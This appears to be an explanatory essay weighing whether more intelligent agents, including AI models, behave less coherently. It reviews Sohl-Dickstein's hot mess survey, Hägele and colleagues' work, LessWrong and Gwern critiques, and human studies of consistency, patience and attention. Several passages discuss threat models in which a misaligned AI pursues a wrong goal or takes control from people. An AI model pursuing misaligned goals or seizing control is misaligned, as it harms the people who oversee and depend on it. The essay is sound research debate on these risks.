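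The robot illustrates the logic but is a weaker example of a superhuman system. If 20 yes-or-no facts about the house matter, there are about a million situations to cover, and with 100 such facts there are about 10³⁰. No designer could write a reflex for each, so a system that copes with new situations must generalise from the ones it has met. Grace accepts that the robot would not pursue tidiness reliably in novel circumstances, where people would most want superhuman help. The Walmart manager is a stronger example, because it could be inventive about supply chains and still, like most human managers, never consider anything outside the job.

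The theorems also put few limits on what an agent wants. An observer can describe any behaviour as maximising some score by giving a high score to whatever the agent did. Even the scholar who loses $60 might enjoy swapping contracts with deans. Gustafsson avoids this problem by treating two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may care about the difference. The consistency requirement then rules out some behaviour, but a perfectly consistent agent might still want only to finish a crossword. Showing that an agent would single-mindedly pursue a vast goal requires a further argument about which goals training produces.

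### Selection for systems that finish long tasks

Developers may make AI more coherent even if no AI repairs itself, because customers pay for finished work. A system with a 1 per cent chance of going permanently off course at each step will finish a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. To finish the longer task half the time, it must cut that chance to about 0.07 per cent or learn to get back on course. A company that trains AI for long tasks is therefore also training it for steadiness, even if unintentionally.

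*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of Hägele and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, drew a comment calling it ridiculous to suppose that agents become less coherent as they become more capable. The commenter pointed to the industry's eagerness to raise AI's time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete. The discussion also covered a possible exception, in which developers improve a system at everything except breaking new problems down into ones it can already solve. Such a system might outdo most people at most tasks and still fail at long, unfamiliar ones. The commenter who described it thought it beside the point, because companies want systems that can do those tasks too.

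Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution selected animals in a similar way, since greater intelligence persists only if animals use it to survive and reproduce. He says this may be why his raters judged living creatures more coherent than AI models of similar intelligence. If he is right, commercial selection could make AI models as coherent as those creatures.

Customers, though, select for coherence within a task. An AI might help one firm win a contract on Monday and help a rival take it away on Tuesday. Both firms would be satisfied, though it would look absurd for a single agent to undo its own work this way. Grace adds that buyers have reasons to avoid anything close to a true maximiser, because it would be hard to direct without side effects. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. So the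 market probably favours systems that stay on course for weeks, without favouring those that pursue a single aim in everything they do.

Machines may also be easier to revise than brains. Engineers can copy a program, change the copy, test it on thousands of cases and discard it if it gets worse, which people can't do with their own brains. But a language model's inner workings come from training, not from piece-by-piece design, and being able to change any number in the model doesn't help much if nobody knows which numbers produce the conflict. The self-repair that Sohl-Dickstein allows for would also need this knowledge. He wonders whether people already do something similar when they form organisations with a mission.

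### More abilities, more parts to coordinate

Sohl-Dickstein argues instead that coherence falls as intelligence rises. He points out that requiring a system to act only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as the system becomes more intelligent, and so more complex.

Conflicts between abilities could grow much faster than the number of abilities. Ten abilities make 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, while 100 make 4,950, or 110 times as many. This assumes that every ability has to fit with every other, which organisations avoid by dividing into teams. If 100 people work in ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders coordinate across teams, there are 495 pairs to manage instead of 4,950, so possible conflicts grow roughly in line with size. A more intelligent system also has more capacity for managing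 conflicts, so complexity alone doesn't settle whether the conflicts or the capacity to manage them would grow faster.

A person can become more capable and less well integrated at the same time. A commenter on the LessWrong critique gives the example of someone who learns a textbook's theorems well enough to solve its exercises, without seeing how they relate to the rest of mathematics or when they would be useful. She has become better at mathematics, but her knowledge fits together less well. She might connect it all later, or she might move on to another textbook.

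### Optimisers among all dynamical systems

Hägele and colleagues make the case from complexity in mathematical terms. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as a pendulum or a language model that produces one word after another. An optimiser is a dynamical system that keeps reducing a fixed measure of error, called a loss. They state that optimisers of a fixed loss have measure zero among all dynamical systems. This means that a system picked at random has zero probability of being one, just as a point picked at random on a ruler has zero probability of being at exactly 10 centimetres. In their blog post, they add that the number of constraints a system must meet to make steady progress often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which its state can vary.

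Suppose each dimension has ten possible settings. Two dimensions then give 100 states and six give a million, and an optimiser has to move in the right direction from every state. If a random rule had an even chance of moving the right way from each state, it would get all 100 right about once in 10³⁰ tries. With a million states, the odds are far worse. Hägele and colleagues argue that broader abilities enlarge the space of states and actions, which adds to the difficulty.

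For the refutation, the LessWrong critic quotes Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. The answer is that systems that can produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero among all dynamical systems, yet language models do both. Developers use a training process that pushes hard towards useful, goal-directed behaviour, rather than picking systems at random.

This reply refutes the argument from rarity. Training repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its errors on examples. In the illustration, it corrects the rule wherever the rule moves the wrong way. Because a model treats similar states similarly, one correction can fix thousands of states. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that AI will not become a coherent optimiser without considerable effort. The critic answers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are making that effort. Still, training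 corrects only what its examples and rewards cover. A system with broader abilities can encounter more situations unlike those it trained on, and its behaviour there depends on how well its steadiness generalises.

Hägele and colleagues also observe that random variation builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. This argument doesn't depend on how rare optimisers are. If every step adds an independent error of the same typical size, the variance of the total error after 100 steps is 100 times that of one step, and the typical error is ten times as large. But if the system removes even a tenth of its accumulated error at each step, the variance never rises above about 5.3 times that of a single step, however long the task.

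Mistakes are hardest to correct when actions are irreversible. An agent that has sent the wrong email to 10,000 customers can apologise, but it cannot unsend the email. Greater intelligence should help an agent notice mistakes sooner and avoid actions it cannot undo, so the mechanism that predicts more disorder on longer tasks also gives more capable systems a way to limit that disorder. Hägele and colleagues offer both observations as motivation and do not investigate either mechanism, though their finding that models' errors vary more on longer tasks fits the second.

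### A company that grows

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing relative coherence with absolute coherence. The commenter with the textbook example, who suggested those terms, cited Google, which is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but much more capable.

A hypothetical software firm starts with eight people in one room. Everyone knows what everyone else is doing, and hardly any reorganisation would get more out of them. Twenty years later it has 8,000 employees. Two departments are building rival messaging apps, and a third has issued a security rule that breaks both. Merging the two teams and rewriting the rule would free hundreds of people, and nobody has made dozens of similar improvements. The firm's relative coherence has fallen, because it is much further from the best it could do with the people it has. But it also runs data centres on four continents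 and ships an operating system whose parts were built by thousands of people and work together. The eight founders could not have coordinated a hundredth of that, so the firm's absolute coherence has risen enormously.

Several of the arguments stop conflicting once relative coherence is distinguished from absolute coherence. Growth in the number of parts is a reason to expect relative coherence to fall, while selection for long tasks is a reason to expect absolute coherence to rise. The money pump is an argument for better relative coherence, because it concerns value that an agent loses through its own inconsistency. It weakens when preventing those losses would take more resources than it saves. The large firm may be right to leave its two messaging teams alone if its managers can earn more by opening a new market, and a very capable AI could similarly tolerate a lot of internal waste.

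Smarter systems may therefore be both messier and able to carry out bigger plans. People who accept both claims can still disagree about whether the messiness grows fast enough to offset the extra power, and about whether the bigger plans serve a single aim.

### Capability multiplied by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula for effective capability, total capability times the coherent fraction, can help with the first of these disagreements. Suppose, using invented figures, that capability rises from 1 to 100 while the coherent fraction falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Effective capability then rises 20-fold, from 0.5 to 10. To cancel the gain, the fraction would have to fall to 0.005. The same thing could happen repeatedly. If another 100-fold rise in capability cut the fraction by the same factor of five, to 0.02, effective capability would rise another 20-fold.

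The capability that the system doesn't apply coherently grows even faster, from 0.5 to 90, a 180-fold increase. If this incoherent activity can cause accidents, the danger from disorder and the danger from competent pursuit of a bad aim both increase.

The formula also treats uncoordinated activity as harmless to the coordinated part, which may be wrong. A company's departments, for example, might delete each other's files rather than merely duplicate work. If every nine units of stray activity undid one unit of useful work, the weaker system would lose only a ninth of its effectiveness, but the stronger one would lose all of it, since its 90 stray units would cancel its 10 useful ones. Sohl-Dickstein answers that researchers can and should measure effective capability directly. Jakub similarly would rather ask how much a system influences its environment than how coherent it is.

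Neither relative nor absolute coherence requires an agent to have one overriding goal, so Grace's objection is strongest here. The stronger system could spread its 10 effective units evenly over 20 unrelated aims, giving each 0.5, which is no more than the weaker system could give to one. The commenter who separated the two kinds of coherence makes a similar point about people, who take up new projects as they learn without needing them to fit a grand plan. But the commenter does not think that lacking an overriding goal makes an agent safe, because people with many unrelated aims and no settled view about ants still build car parks over anthills.

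## A survey of expert judgements on intelligence and coherence

Arguments like these do not settle whether coherence falls as intelligence rises. In March 2023 Sohl-Dickstein looked for evidence in an informal survey of 14 scientists he knew. He wanted to test an assumption behind the common fear that a superintelligent machine with slightly wrong aims would pursue them to disaster. The assumption is that such a machine would be "supercoherent", which he defines as behaving much more coherently than any human or human institution.

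He doubted this because people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, sabotage themselves all the time. He had also seen no sign of hidden purposes in the language models he had watched. Their unexpected behavior was usually ill-conceived, and slightly rewording the request could change it. He turned these doubts into the hot mess hypothesis, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

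He also wanted data because of his background in computational neuroscience, the field of his doctorate. Theories of the brain contradicted one another for years because the experiments of the time were too limited to refute any of them. He thinks speculation about future AI is in a similar state.

### How the survey worked

Sohl-Dickstein surveyed volunteers' opinions because there is no agreed measure of intelligence or coherence that covers ants, companies and AI models alike. He thought this was fair because the argument he was testing relies on the same loosely defined terms. The volunteers all had a PhD or were working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most often, both.

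Four volunteers drew up lists of well-known AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, with 60 entities in all. Five volunteers then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the intelligence raters had also listed the organisms.

The coherence raters received one question phrased in three ways. It asked how well the pursuit of a single fixed utility function explained the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a self-undermining mess. For AI models, the raters had to consider only behaviour in use, not during training.

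Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the volunteers his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each rater. Nobody ranked the entities on both intelligence and coherence, so no rater could adjust one ranking to fit a theory about the other. Volunteers also chose the entities, which kept him from picking ones that suited his hypothesis.

However, the list of people ran only from about median intelligence upwards, because the volunteer who wrote it was uncomfortable naming anyone as unusually stupid. It also included fictional characters, whom Sohl-Dickstein analysed separately, as he had agreed to do before the ranking began. Some raters placed these characters among real people, while others gave them the lowest possible intelligence or put them with the organisations, and he could not interpret the results.

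### What the raters agreed and disagreed on

Sohl-Dickstein plotted each entity's average intelligence ranking against its average coherence ranking. Higher intelligence went with lower coherence among living creatures, among organisations and among AI models.

At the same judged intelligence, AI models were rated far less coherent than living creatures, so the three classes did not fall on a single line. Sohl-Dickstein warns that comparisons between classes are less reliable than comparisons within one. At least one rater ranked every organisation above every individual human in intelligence because organisations consist of humans and the rater saw no other way to compare them.

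The AI models' position on the intelligence scale also looks doubtful. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reader who went through the raw rankings reported that only two of the five raters had placed GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, above an oak tree in intelligence. If the raters placed AI models too low, the chart compares them with plants and simple animals, which the raters considered very coherent. If they had judged GPT-3 about as intelligent as a dog, its low coherence would have stood out less. Such an error would affect the gap between the classes more than the trend among AI models.

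The raters largely agreed about intelligence, even across classes, but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein reports that the trend is larger than the standard errors, which estimate how uncertain each average is. But he says the disagreement should make people suspicious of what the coherence question measures.

Purely random disagreement would blur a real trend without creating a false one, but if raters read the question differently, their average could show a misleadingly strong trend even when half of them see none. Suppose three of the six coherence raters take "coherent" to mean "simple" and exactly reverse the order of intelligence, while the other three see no connection and in effect rank at random. The averaged coherence ranks would still correlate with intelligence at about −0.87. The most and least intelligent entities would be about 30 places apart on average, with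 standard errors of about 8 places.

The question's wording made different readings likely. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argued that the question mixes at least two notions of coherence. For example, a hospital that treats patients, trains doctors and runs research scores low on the first phrasing because it has no single fixed goal, but scores high on the third if its departments help one another.

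### Simple behaviour is easy to describe

Several commenters suspected that the raters had mistaken simplicity for coherence. One gave the example of a ball rolling downhill, which fits the description "minimising its potential energy" very well but doesn't pursue anything. Another imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree will not pull the lever when it needs water, yet it seems more coherent than a rat because its behaviour is simpler to describe.

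The same bias can affect how people see mistakes. One commenter suggested that more intelligent agents have more options to choose from, so more of their errors look muddled. In the commenter's example, a person who runs the heater with the window open looks muddled, while a thermostat that does so looks merely limited because nobody expects it to close a window.

This objection is persuasive, because the first phrasing of the question was directly about how well a certain kind of explanation fits. The objection could account for the trend among living creatures and much of the trend among AI models, since a program that only labels images is easier to describe than one that answers questions about anything. The commenter was less sure that it applied to comparisons between humans or between organisations.

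If simplicity explains the trend, the trend should weaken among humans, who are all about equally complicated. The reader who examined the raw rankings thought the humans alone gave the hypothesis little support, although Sohl-Dickstein says the pattern holds for them too. But the list included nobody of below-median intelligence, and a narrower range would weaken even a real correlation, so the human rankings can't show whether simplicity explains the trend.

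A related suggestion was that intelligent things live in more varied environments, and that people mistake the resulting variety of behaviour for incoherence. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, replied that amoebas live everywhere humans do and in many places humans don't, that ants occupy a wider range of habitats than sloths, and that thermostats work in deep-space probes. Judging by these examples, variety of environment doesn't explain the ratings, though variety of behaviour still might, and Gwern thought it did.

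### Well-known organisations are a selected group

Another commenter objected that the list included only organisations that people had heard of. Intelligence and coherence both help an organisation become well known, so selection could make the two look negatively correlated, as it did with brilliance and reliability among the university's staff.

This objection is a good reason to give the trend among organisations little weight, though it doesn't prove that selection caused the trend. Someone could test that by drawing companies at random from a public register and having people who know those companies rate them. The objection might also apply to the people and the AI models, since Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known examples of both. The commenter did not extend it to organisms, and it works less well there, because organisms such as oak trees don't become familiar by being clever or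 well organised.

### Judging appearances

One commenter wrote that it was misleading to say the survey found an inverse correlation between intelligence and coherence, because it found one only between people's ratings of them. Sohl-Dickstein had already raised the possibility that the ratings don't reflect actual coherence. He says crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand fewer of a crow's actions, and a well-motivated action looks incoherent to people who don't understand it.

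The raters' expertise helps only a little. A neuroscientist may know a lot about crows' brains without knowing what a particular crow is trying to do. For some entities, it is unclear what the raters could have been judging. Gwern thought it absurd to ask how coherent an agent ResNet-18 is, since it is a small image classifier and nobody in the survey could say what, if anything, it wants.

If people rate crows as incoherent partly because they cannot understand what crows do, they would probably rate a superhuman AI whose plans they could not understand as even more incoherent, even if its behaviour were orderly.

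### Gwern's amoebas

Gwern thought it unnecessary to argue about rater error, because the essay's reasoning would fail even if the survey were perfectly accurate. He reconstructed it as two premises and a conclusion:

1. A more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent.
2. More powerful agents are less coherent.
3. So more powerful agents can't harm weaker ones, and superintelligent AI can't harm humans.

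He then rewrote the essay from the point of view of amoebas, who worry that a human running a food factory will wipe them out with bleach and soap. The amoebas survey microbes, humans and human organisations and find that coherence falls as intelligence rises. They conclude that creating humans is unlikely to lead to superamoeba pursuit of a wrong goal, but in reality people kill amoebas whenever they clean a sink.

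Gwern uses the parody to dispute the first premise but accepts the second, the one the survey supports. Gwern also gives a human example, the US Congress, which may rank near the bottom for coherence but still passes laws that bind people and often harm them.

The parody refutes the first premise, but Sohl-Dickstein never states that premise, and he accepts that incoherent AI would be risky. He compares the risks to industrial accidents and misinformation, and his main conclusion is that AI is unlikely to pursue a misaligned goal with superhuman consistency. The parody doesn't refute that conclusion, because a person cleaning a sink isn't pursuing any goal about amoebas. It does undermine his suggestion that people should worry less about misaligned AI as an existential threat, since an accident caused by a much stronger agent can be as deadly to the weaker one as a deliberate attack.

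The example of amoebas killed by soap shows that a disorderly but powerful agent can kill in great numbers, but not that it would cause an extinction, because soap doesn't endanger amoebas as a group. The dodo is a better example of extinction, since it died out within about a century of Dutch sailors landing on Mauritius, though nobody planned to exterminate it.

Gwern suggests a weaker first premise that could be defensible, which is that a powerful agent's incoherence makes it less dangerous than its power alone would imply. Anyone who relies on this version has to say how fast incoherence grows compared with power, a question that also arises for the rough formula of capability times coherence. They must also avoid counting incoherence twice. If an AI completes 60 per cent of week-long projects, for instance, that figure already accounts for the projects it failed because it lost track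 of them.

He adds that a powerful agent's rare accidents can get worse even if its behaviour varies less relative to its size, and compares this to insurance. If claims on each policy average £1,000 a year, with a standard deviation of £1,000, an insurer with 100 independent policies expects to pay £100,000, give or take about £10,000. With 10,000 policies, it expects to pay £10 million, give or take about £100,000. The variation falls from 10 per cent of the expected total to 1 per cent, but the excess claims in a comparably bad year are ten times as large.

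Other commenters rejected the claim that fears about AI depend on supercoherence. One was planning for AIs that are about as incoherent as humans, at least at first. Another thought that a second intelligent species as coherent as humans would be coherent enough to kill people or take control from them.

### What ratings can and cannot establish

Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive, because it collected the subjective judgements of a few people with similar backgrounds. It is reasonable evidence about how such people use the words "intelligence" and "coherence". They rank intelligence in much the same way, differ over coherence, and on average call simpler things more coherent. In its blog post on the 2026 follow-up by Hägele and colleagues, Anthropic also presents the finding as a matter of judgement, writing that smarter entities "are subjectively judged to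 behave less coherently".

That challenges anyone who treats supercoherence as part of the meaning of "superintelligent". It doesn't affect arguments about mechanisms, such as the money pump or selection for long tasks, because those don't depend on how people use the word.

The ratings are even less useful for predicting how superhuman AI would behave. A reader of Jakub's notes objected that AI is developed very differently from how humans and animals came about. This weakens forecasts based on the humans and animals in the survey, but not those based on the AI models. However, the survey covered only a few models, all from early 2023 or before, and they differed in purpose as well as ability.

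Another commenter expected coherence to start rising only well above average human intelligence, once agents can see that coherence would serve their other aims. The survey can't test this because it included no superhuman AI. The commenter disliked holding a belief that no current experiment could refute, which is the situation Sohl-Dickstein complains about.

Sohl-Dickstein suggests that researchers could improve the survey by varying the wording of the coherence question to see how the trend changes. They could also ask many more people to compare two entities at a time, such as an ostrich and an ant, and compute scores from the answers, as chess federations do for players.

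He says it would be better still to replace opinions with measurements. For an AI model, researchers could test how much its performance changes after small changes to the task. For an animal or a company, they could find its scarcest resource, such as food or staff time, and estimate how much of it goes to activities that don't serve survival and reproduction or the company's mission. He admits that this requires debatable choices, including whether to count learning and play as serving survival. If researchers counted play as waste, young crows would be rated less coherent than animals that never play, even if playing helps the crows find food as adults.

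## Focus, consistency and ability among humans

Economists have tested whether people's choices contradict one another, and psychologists have tested how long people will wait for a reward and how well they keep a task in mind. People who score highly on reasoning tests do slightly better than others on most of these measures. If higher ability went with less focus and consistency, they should do worse on at least some of them.

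### Choices that contradict each other

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 problems each. In each problem, the participant divided points between two accounts, at an exchange rate that changed from problem to problem. At the end, a computer picked one problem and one of its two accounts at random, and paid out the points in that account. Choi and colleagues tested whether any single set of preferences could have produced all 25 choices. No individual split was correct, because a cautious person might divide the points evenly while a bolder one put everything into the account with the better exchange rate.

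In an invented example, a participant can put up to 60 points into the first account, up to 100 into the second, or any proportional mixture. She chooses 42 in the first and 30 in the second, although 20 and 48 would have used only 81 per cent of her budget. In a later problem the limits are 100 and 60, and she chooses 20 and 48, although 42 and 30 would have used only 92 per cent. If she prefers more points to fewer, no ranking of the two splits fits both choices. The contradiction disappears if her budgets shrink by about 8 per cent, because she could then no longer choose 42 and 30 in the second problem, so her score is 0.92. The same method detects longer cycles, such as the scholar's with her three contracts. A score of 1 means that some utility function fits every choice.

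The Dutch participants averaged 0.881. The less educated scored 2.6 percentage points lower than the more educated, and older people 5.1 points lower than younger ones. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954 on 50 problems, which gave them more chances to contradict themselves.

Education is only a rough guide to ability, but 467 of the Dutch participants had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each of its three questions has a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. Scores on the test had a correlation of 0.19 with consistency. If both measures follow bell curves, about 56 per cent of people above average on one are above average on the other, compared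 with 50 per cent by chance.

A person can also get a perfect score by following a silly rule, such as always putting every point into the first account. She never contradicts herself, but she often buys the more expensive account for no reason. As with the oak tree in the survey, simple behaviour looks coherent. Only 29 participants came close to behaving this way. Choi and colleagues also computed a stricter score, which penalises anyone who favours the more expensive account. The average fell to 0.733, but the differences between groups were similar, so simple rules probably don't explain those differences.

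Choi and colleagues compared households with similar incomes, education and occupations, and found that each standard deviation of extra consistency on the test, by whoever managed the household's money, was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. The estimate is imprecise because the main analysis covered only 517 households, but it hardly changed when they allowed for past income, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness. Wealth results from many decisions over many years, so this is a small piece of evidence that consistency on the test's 25 problems reflects how people run their lives.

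### Truck drivers

*Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009) studied 1,066 trainee drivers at an American trucking company. In one experiment, each trainee chose repeatedly between a lottery, such as an even chance of $10 or $2, and a guaranteed payment that rose each time. To be consistent, someone who chose $5 over the lottery should also choose $6 over it. Trainees in the top quarter on a non-verbal IQ test were about 25 per cent more likely to choose consistently than those in the bottom quarter, and about 15 per cent more likely to do so when choosing between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, schooling, income and personality.

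IQ correlated with consistency at 0.22 for the lotteries and 0.21 for the delayed payments. The two kinds of consistency correlated with each other at only 0.24. Among 624 Dutch people who took part in two experiments, Choi and colleagues' score correlated at just 0.18 with a measure of how rarely people chose at random. The tests may be crude, or consistency may vary from one kind of decision to another. Either way, these experiments don't show that people have a single trait of coherence that intelligence could raise or lower.

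The trainees' careers are better evidence of whether able people stick with things. The company lent them the cost of their training and cancelled the debt after a year's service, yet more than half left before then. Trainees in the top quarter for IQ were roughly twice as likely to stay six months as those in the bottom quarter. Much of this difference seems to come from planning. Burks and colleagues had the trainees play a game against a computer in which the two sides take turns adding one, two or three points to a total, and each tries to bring it to 15. Reasoning backwards from the goal helps a player win. After accounting for scores on this game, they found that IQ was a weaker predictor of who stayed.

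Burks and colleagues give two reasons for the link with planning. Good planners can predict whether they will tolerate weeks away from home, and the company is less likely to dismiss them for late deliveries. Only the second reason is about how well people coordinate their actions once they have started.

### Waiting for a larger reward

An agent with long-term aims also needs patience, which is different from consistency. A man who always takes $45 today over $80 next month is very impatient but consistent. Psychologists call this preference for smaller, sooner rewards "delay discounting."

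*Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined 24 studies and found that more intelligent people discount delayed rewards less, with an average correlation of −0.23. It found no sign that journals had published only the favourable results. The link was weaker in studies that left the payment partly to chance, for example by paying for one randomly selected choice. Burks and colleagues, who paid that way, found correlations of only 0.13 to 0.14 between IQ and patience.

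Later large studies have mostly agreed with Shamosh and Gray. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* (Keidel, Rramani and colleagues, 2021) cites correlations between intelligence and patience of 0.17 to 0.31. It also notes that when the same people take a patience test twice, their two scores correlate at between 0.5 and 0.8, and noise of this kind makes any real link look weaker. If the patience test has a reliability of 0.65 and the IQ test one of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.30 will be measured as about 0.23. The true correlation in humans is therefore probably somewhat stronger than the raw figures, though still modest.

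Shamosh and Gray found a stronger link between intelligence and patience in samples with higher average intelligence. This detail matters most for extrapolation, because the link should have been weaker in those samples if the benefit of intelligence ran out at some level. Keidel and colleagues advise caution, because 24 studies are few for such comparisons and the more intelligent samples also differed in other ways, such as education. Still, nothing in these findings suggests that patience starts to fall near the top of the human range.

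Genetic data support the same conclusion. Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci*, analysed 134,935 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe. They estimated genetic correlations, which measure how far the genetic differences associated with one trait are also associated with another. Steep discounting had a genetic correlation of −0.39 with intelligence and +0.33 with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition whose symptoms include distractibility. If genes for high intelligence tended to make people impatient, its correlation with steep discounting should be positive. But genetic correlations don't establish causation. Steep discounting had a stronger correlation with years of education, at −0.57, so schooling or family circumstances could explain part of the link between discounting and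 intelligence.

### Holding a task in mind

The strongest human evidence concerns attention control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and resist distractions. In the antisaccade task, for example, something flashes on one side of a screen and the participant has to look at the other side. The instruction is easy to understand, but people tend to look at the flash whenever they lose track of the goal.

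Performance on such tasks correlates with working memory, which in turn correlates with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) reports a correlation between working memory and fluid intelligence as high as 0.70 to 0.80, far above any in the experiments on choice. According to Burgoyne and Engle (2020), this correlation nearly disappears once researchers account for attention control. *Beyond Working Memory Capacity* (Lee and Engle, 2026) reviews studies of learning, decision-making, multitasking and other activities, and concludes that much of what working memory predicts may come from attention control and not from storage alone.

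Other researchers doubt that attention control explains so much. The 2023 paper notes that correlations can't show which ability causes which, and that training people on a working-memory task improves that task but hardly changes their intelligence. In *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together*, Li and Birney (2026) tried to get closer to causes by varying how much attention control a single task needed and how many relationships people had to combine at once. Their main study tested 146 people. They conclude that the two demands matter to fluid intelligence only in combination, which would make good focus one contributor to intelligence among others.

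Part of the link also comes from the tests themselves. A reasoning test requires many minutes of concentration, so a person whose mind wanders will score lower than she would on reasoning ability alone. A program that answers each question separately doesn't need to sustain concentration, so it could score high even if it would lose track of a long task. The strong correlation in humans is therefore a poor basis for predicting that machines with high test scores will be focused.

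Laboratory tasks also fail to capture what people usually mean by a scattered genius, because the experimenter chooses the task and the participant only has to do it. The stereotypical brilliant professor may concentrate superbly on whatever is in front of her and still start five books and finish none. Personality questionnaires come closer to measuring this, because they cover habits such as doing chores at once and working accurately. Keidel and colleagues report that in a study of 5,888 people, conscientiousness correlated at only −0.09 with delay discounting, so patience in an experiment is weak evidence of orderliness at home.

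### Where ability brings no order, or goes with less

Some evidence does fit the stereotype. In 2003 Carson, Peterson and Higgins compared bright young people who had many creative achievements with those who had few. They measured latent inhibition, the tendency to keep ignoring something that earlier proved irrelevant. A person with strong latent inhibition who has learned to ignore a background noise will be slow to notice when the noise becomes relevant. The high creative achievers had weaker latent inhibition, so they noticed more of what most people filter out.

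Here a mental strength does go with letting in more distraction, but the comparison is between more and less creative people within a group of high intelligence, so it doesn't show that intelligence weakens the filter. The creative achievers had also finished enough work to count as achievers. This may be because filtering and holding a goal are separate abilities. *Working Memory Capacity Depends on Attention Control, but Not Selective Attention*, another 2023 paper, found that attention control explained differences in working memory while the ability to filter out irrelevant information did not. If so, a person could notice every sound in the room and still return to her manuscript each time.

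Vivid imagination may also come with less patience. Keidel and colleagues cite a study of 154 people that found a correlation of about 0.25 between vivid mental imagery and impatience. Picturing a future holiday clearly might be expected to help people save for it, but perhaps those with vivid imagery also picture the immediate reward more vividly. The finding needs replication, and vivid imagery is not the same as intelligence.

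Research on bias raises a more serious difficulty. In 2012 West, Meserve and Stanovich asked people how prone they were to several well-known errors of judgement and how prone others were. Most thought they were less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. People with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's.

This result weakens the argument that a superintelligent agent would notice and repair its own inconsistencies. Greater ability seems to reduce contradictions in people's simple choices without helping them see their own faults, so the reduction probably doesn't come from self-inspection. An AI might have better access to its own workings than people have to theirs, but the human data give no reason to think that intelligence alone would provide that access.

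Burks and colleagues found a smaller exception. In a trust game, higher-scoring trainees were generally better at predicting what others would do, but the top quarter significantly underestimated how much money people would send to a partner who had sent them nothing. Perhaps these trainees worked out what a selfish player would do and forgot that many people are not selfish.

The stereotype of the brilliant but disorganised person can also persist when ability and consistency have a weak positive correlation. If the correlation is 0.2 and both traits follow bell curves, about 27 per cent of people three standard deviations above average in ability will be less consistent than the average person. Anyone who works among brilliant people will therefore meet many disorganised ones, even though the proportion is lower than elsewhere.

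### Stability and flexibility

Psychologists study a trade-off between keeping firmly to one task and switching easily to another. In a typical experiment, a person sees a digit in blue or red. If it is blue, she presses the left key for odd and the right key for even. If it is red, she presses left for digits below five and right for digits above five. She is slower when the colour changes from one digit to the next, a delay psychologists call the switch cost. She is also slower when the two rules require different keys, as they do for 7 (left if blue, right if red) but not for 3 (left in either colour).

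The second delay measures stability, because someone who held only the current rule in mind would not notice that the other rule called for a different response. The switch cost measures flexibility. Stability and flexibility could easily conflict, since the more strongly a person activates one rule, the more she has to undo when the colour changes.

In 2018 Musslick and colleagues simulated this conflict in a neural network. When they let the network activate its current task more strongly, it performed that task better but took longer to switch to another, so the best strength depended on how often the task changed. Human concentration may be limited for a similar reason rather than by a defect, since an animal that concentrated as hard as possible would be slow to respond when something more important came up.

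A simplified formula, which is not theirs, shows how the balance works. Let s be how strongly a system holds on to its task, and suppose that distraction adds 100/s milliseconds to each trial and every switch adds 100 × s milliseconds. If one trial in four is a switch, the average delay is 100/s + 25s. It is lowest at s = 2, where distraction and switching add 50 milliseconds each, for a total of 100. If only one trial in a hundred is a switch, the best s is 10, and the total falls to 20 milliseconds. A writer who is rarely interrupted should therefore hold on to her task much more strongly than a receptionist, who is interrupted often.

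The same formula shows why comparing individuals may hide the trade-off, as in the budget model. Suppose a second system switches tasks more efficiently, so that each switch adds only 25s milliseconds. With a switch on every fourth trial, it does best at s = 4, where it holds its task twice as firmly as the first system and loses half as much time in total. The more capable system is both more stable and more flexible, although each system still has to trade one against the other.

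Egner, a psychologist, argues that people don't face a strict choice between staying focused and switching readily. If a single setting controlled both, anything that made people readier to switch would also make them more distractible. In 2022 Geddert and Egner tested this by separately varying how often the task changed and how often the two rules called for different responses. People's performance suffered less from switching when the task changed often, and they became better at ignoring the irrelevant rule when the rules often conflicted. Neither improvement brought the loss in the other ability that a single setting would require.

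This is strong evidence against a fixed trade-off between the two, at least over the range of these experiments, but it doesn't rule out a trade-off at the extremes. People who have to switch every second or two have limited time to prepare, and few laboratory participants work close to the limit of their concentration. The results from Musslick's network and Egner's participants are compatible if people normally have spare capacity and the trade-off appears only when it runs out.

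### Whether a machine would share the mechanism

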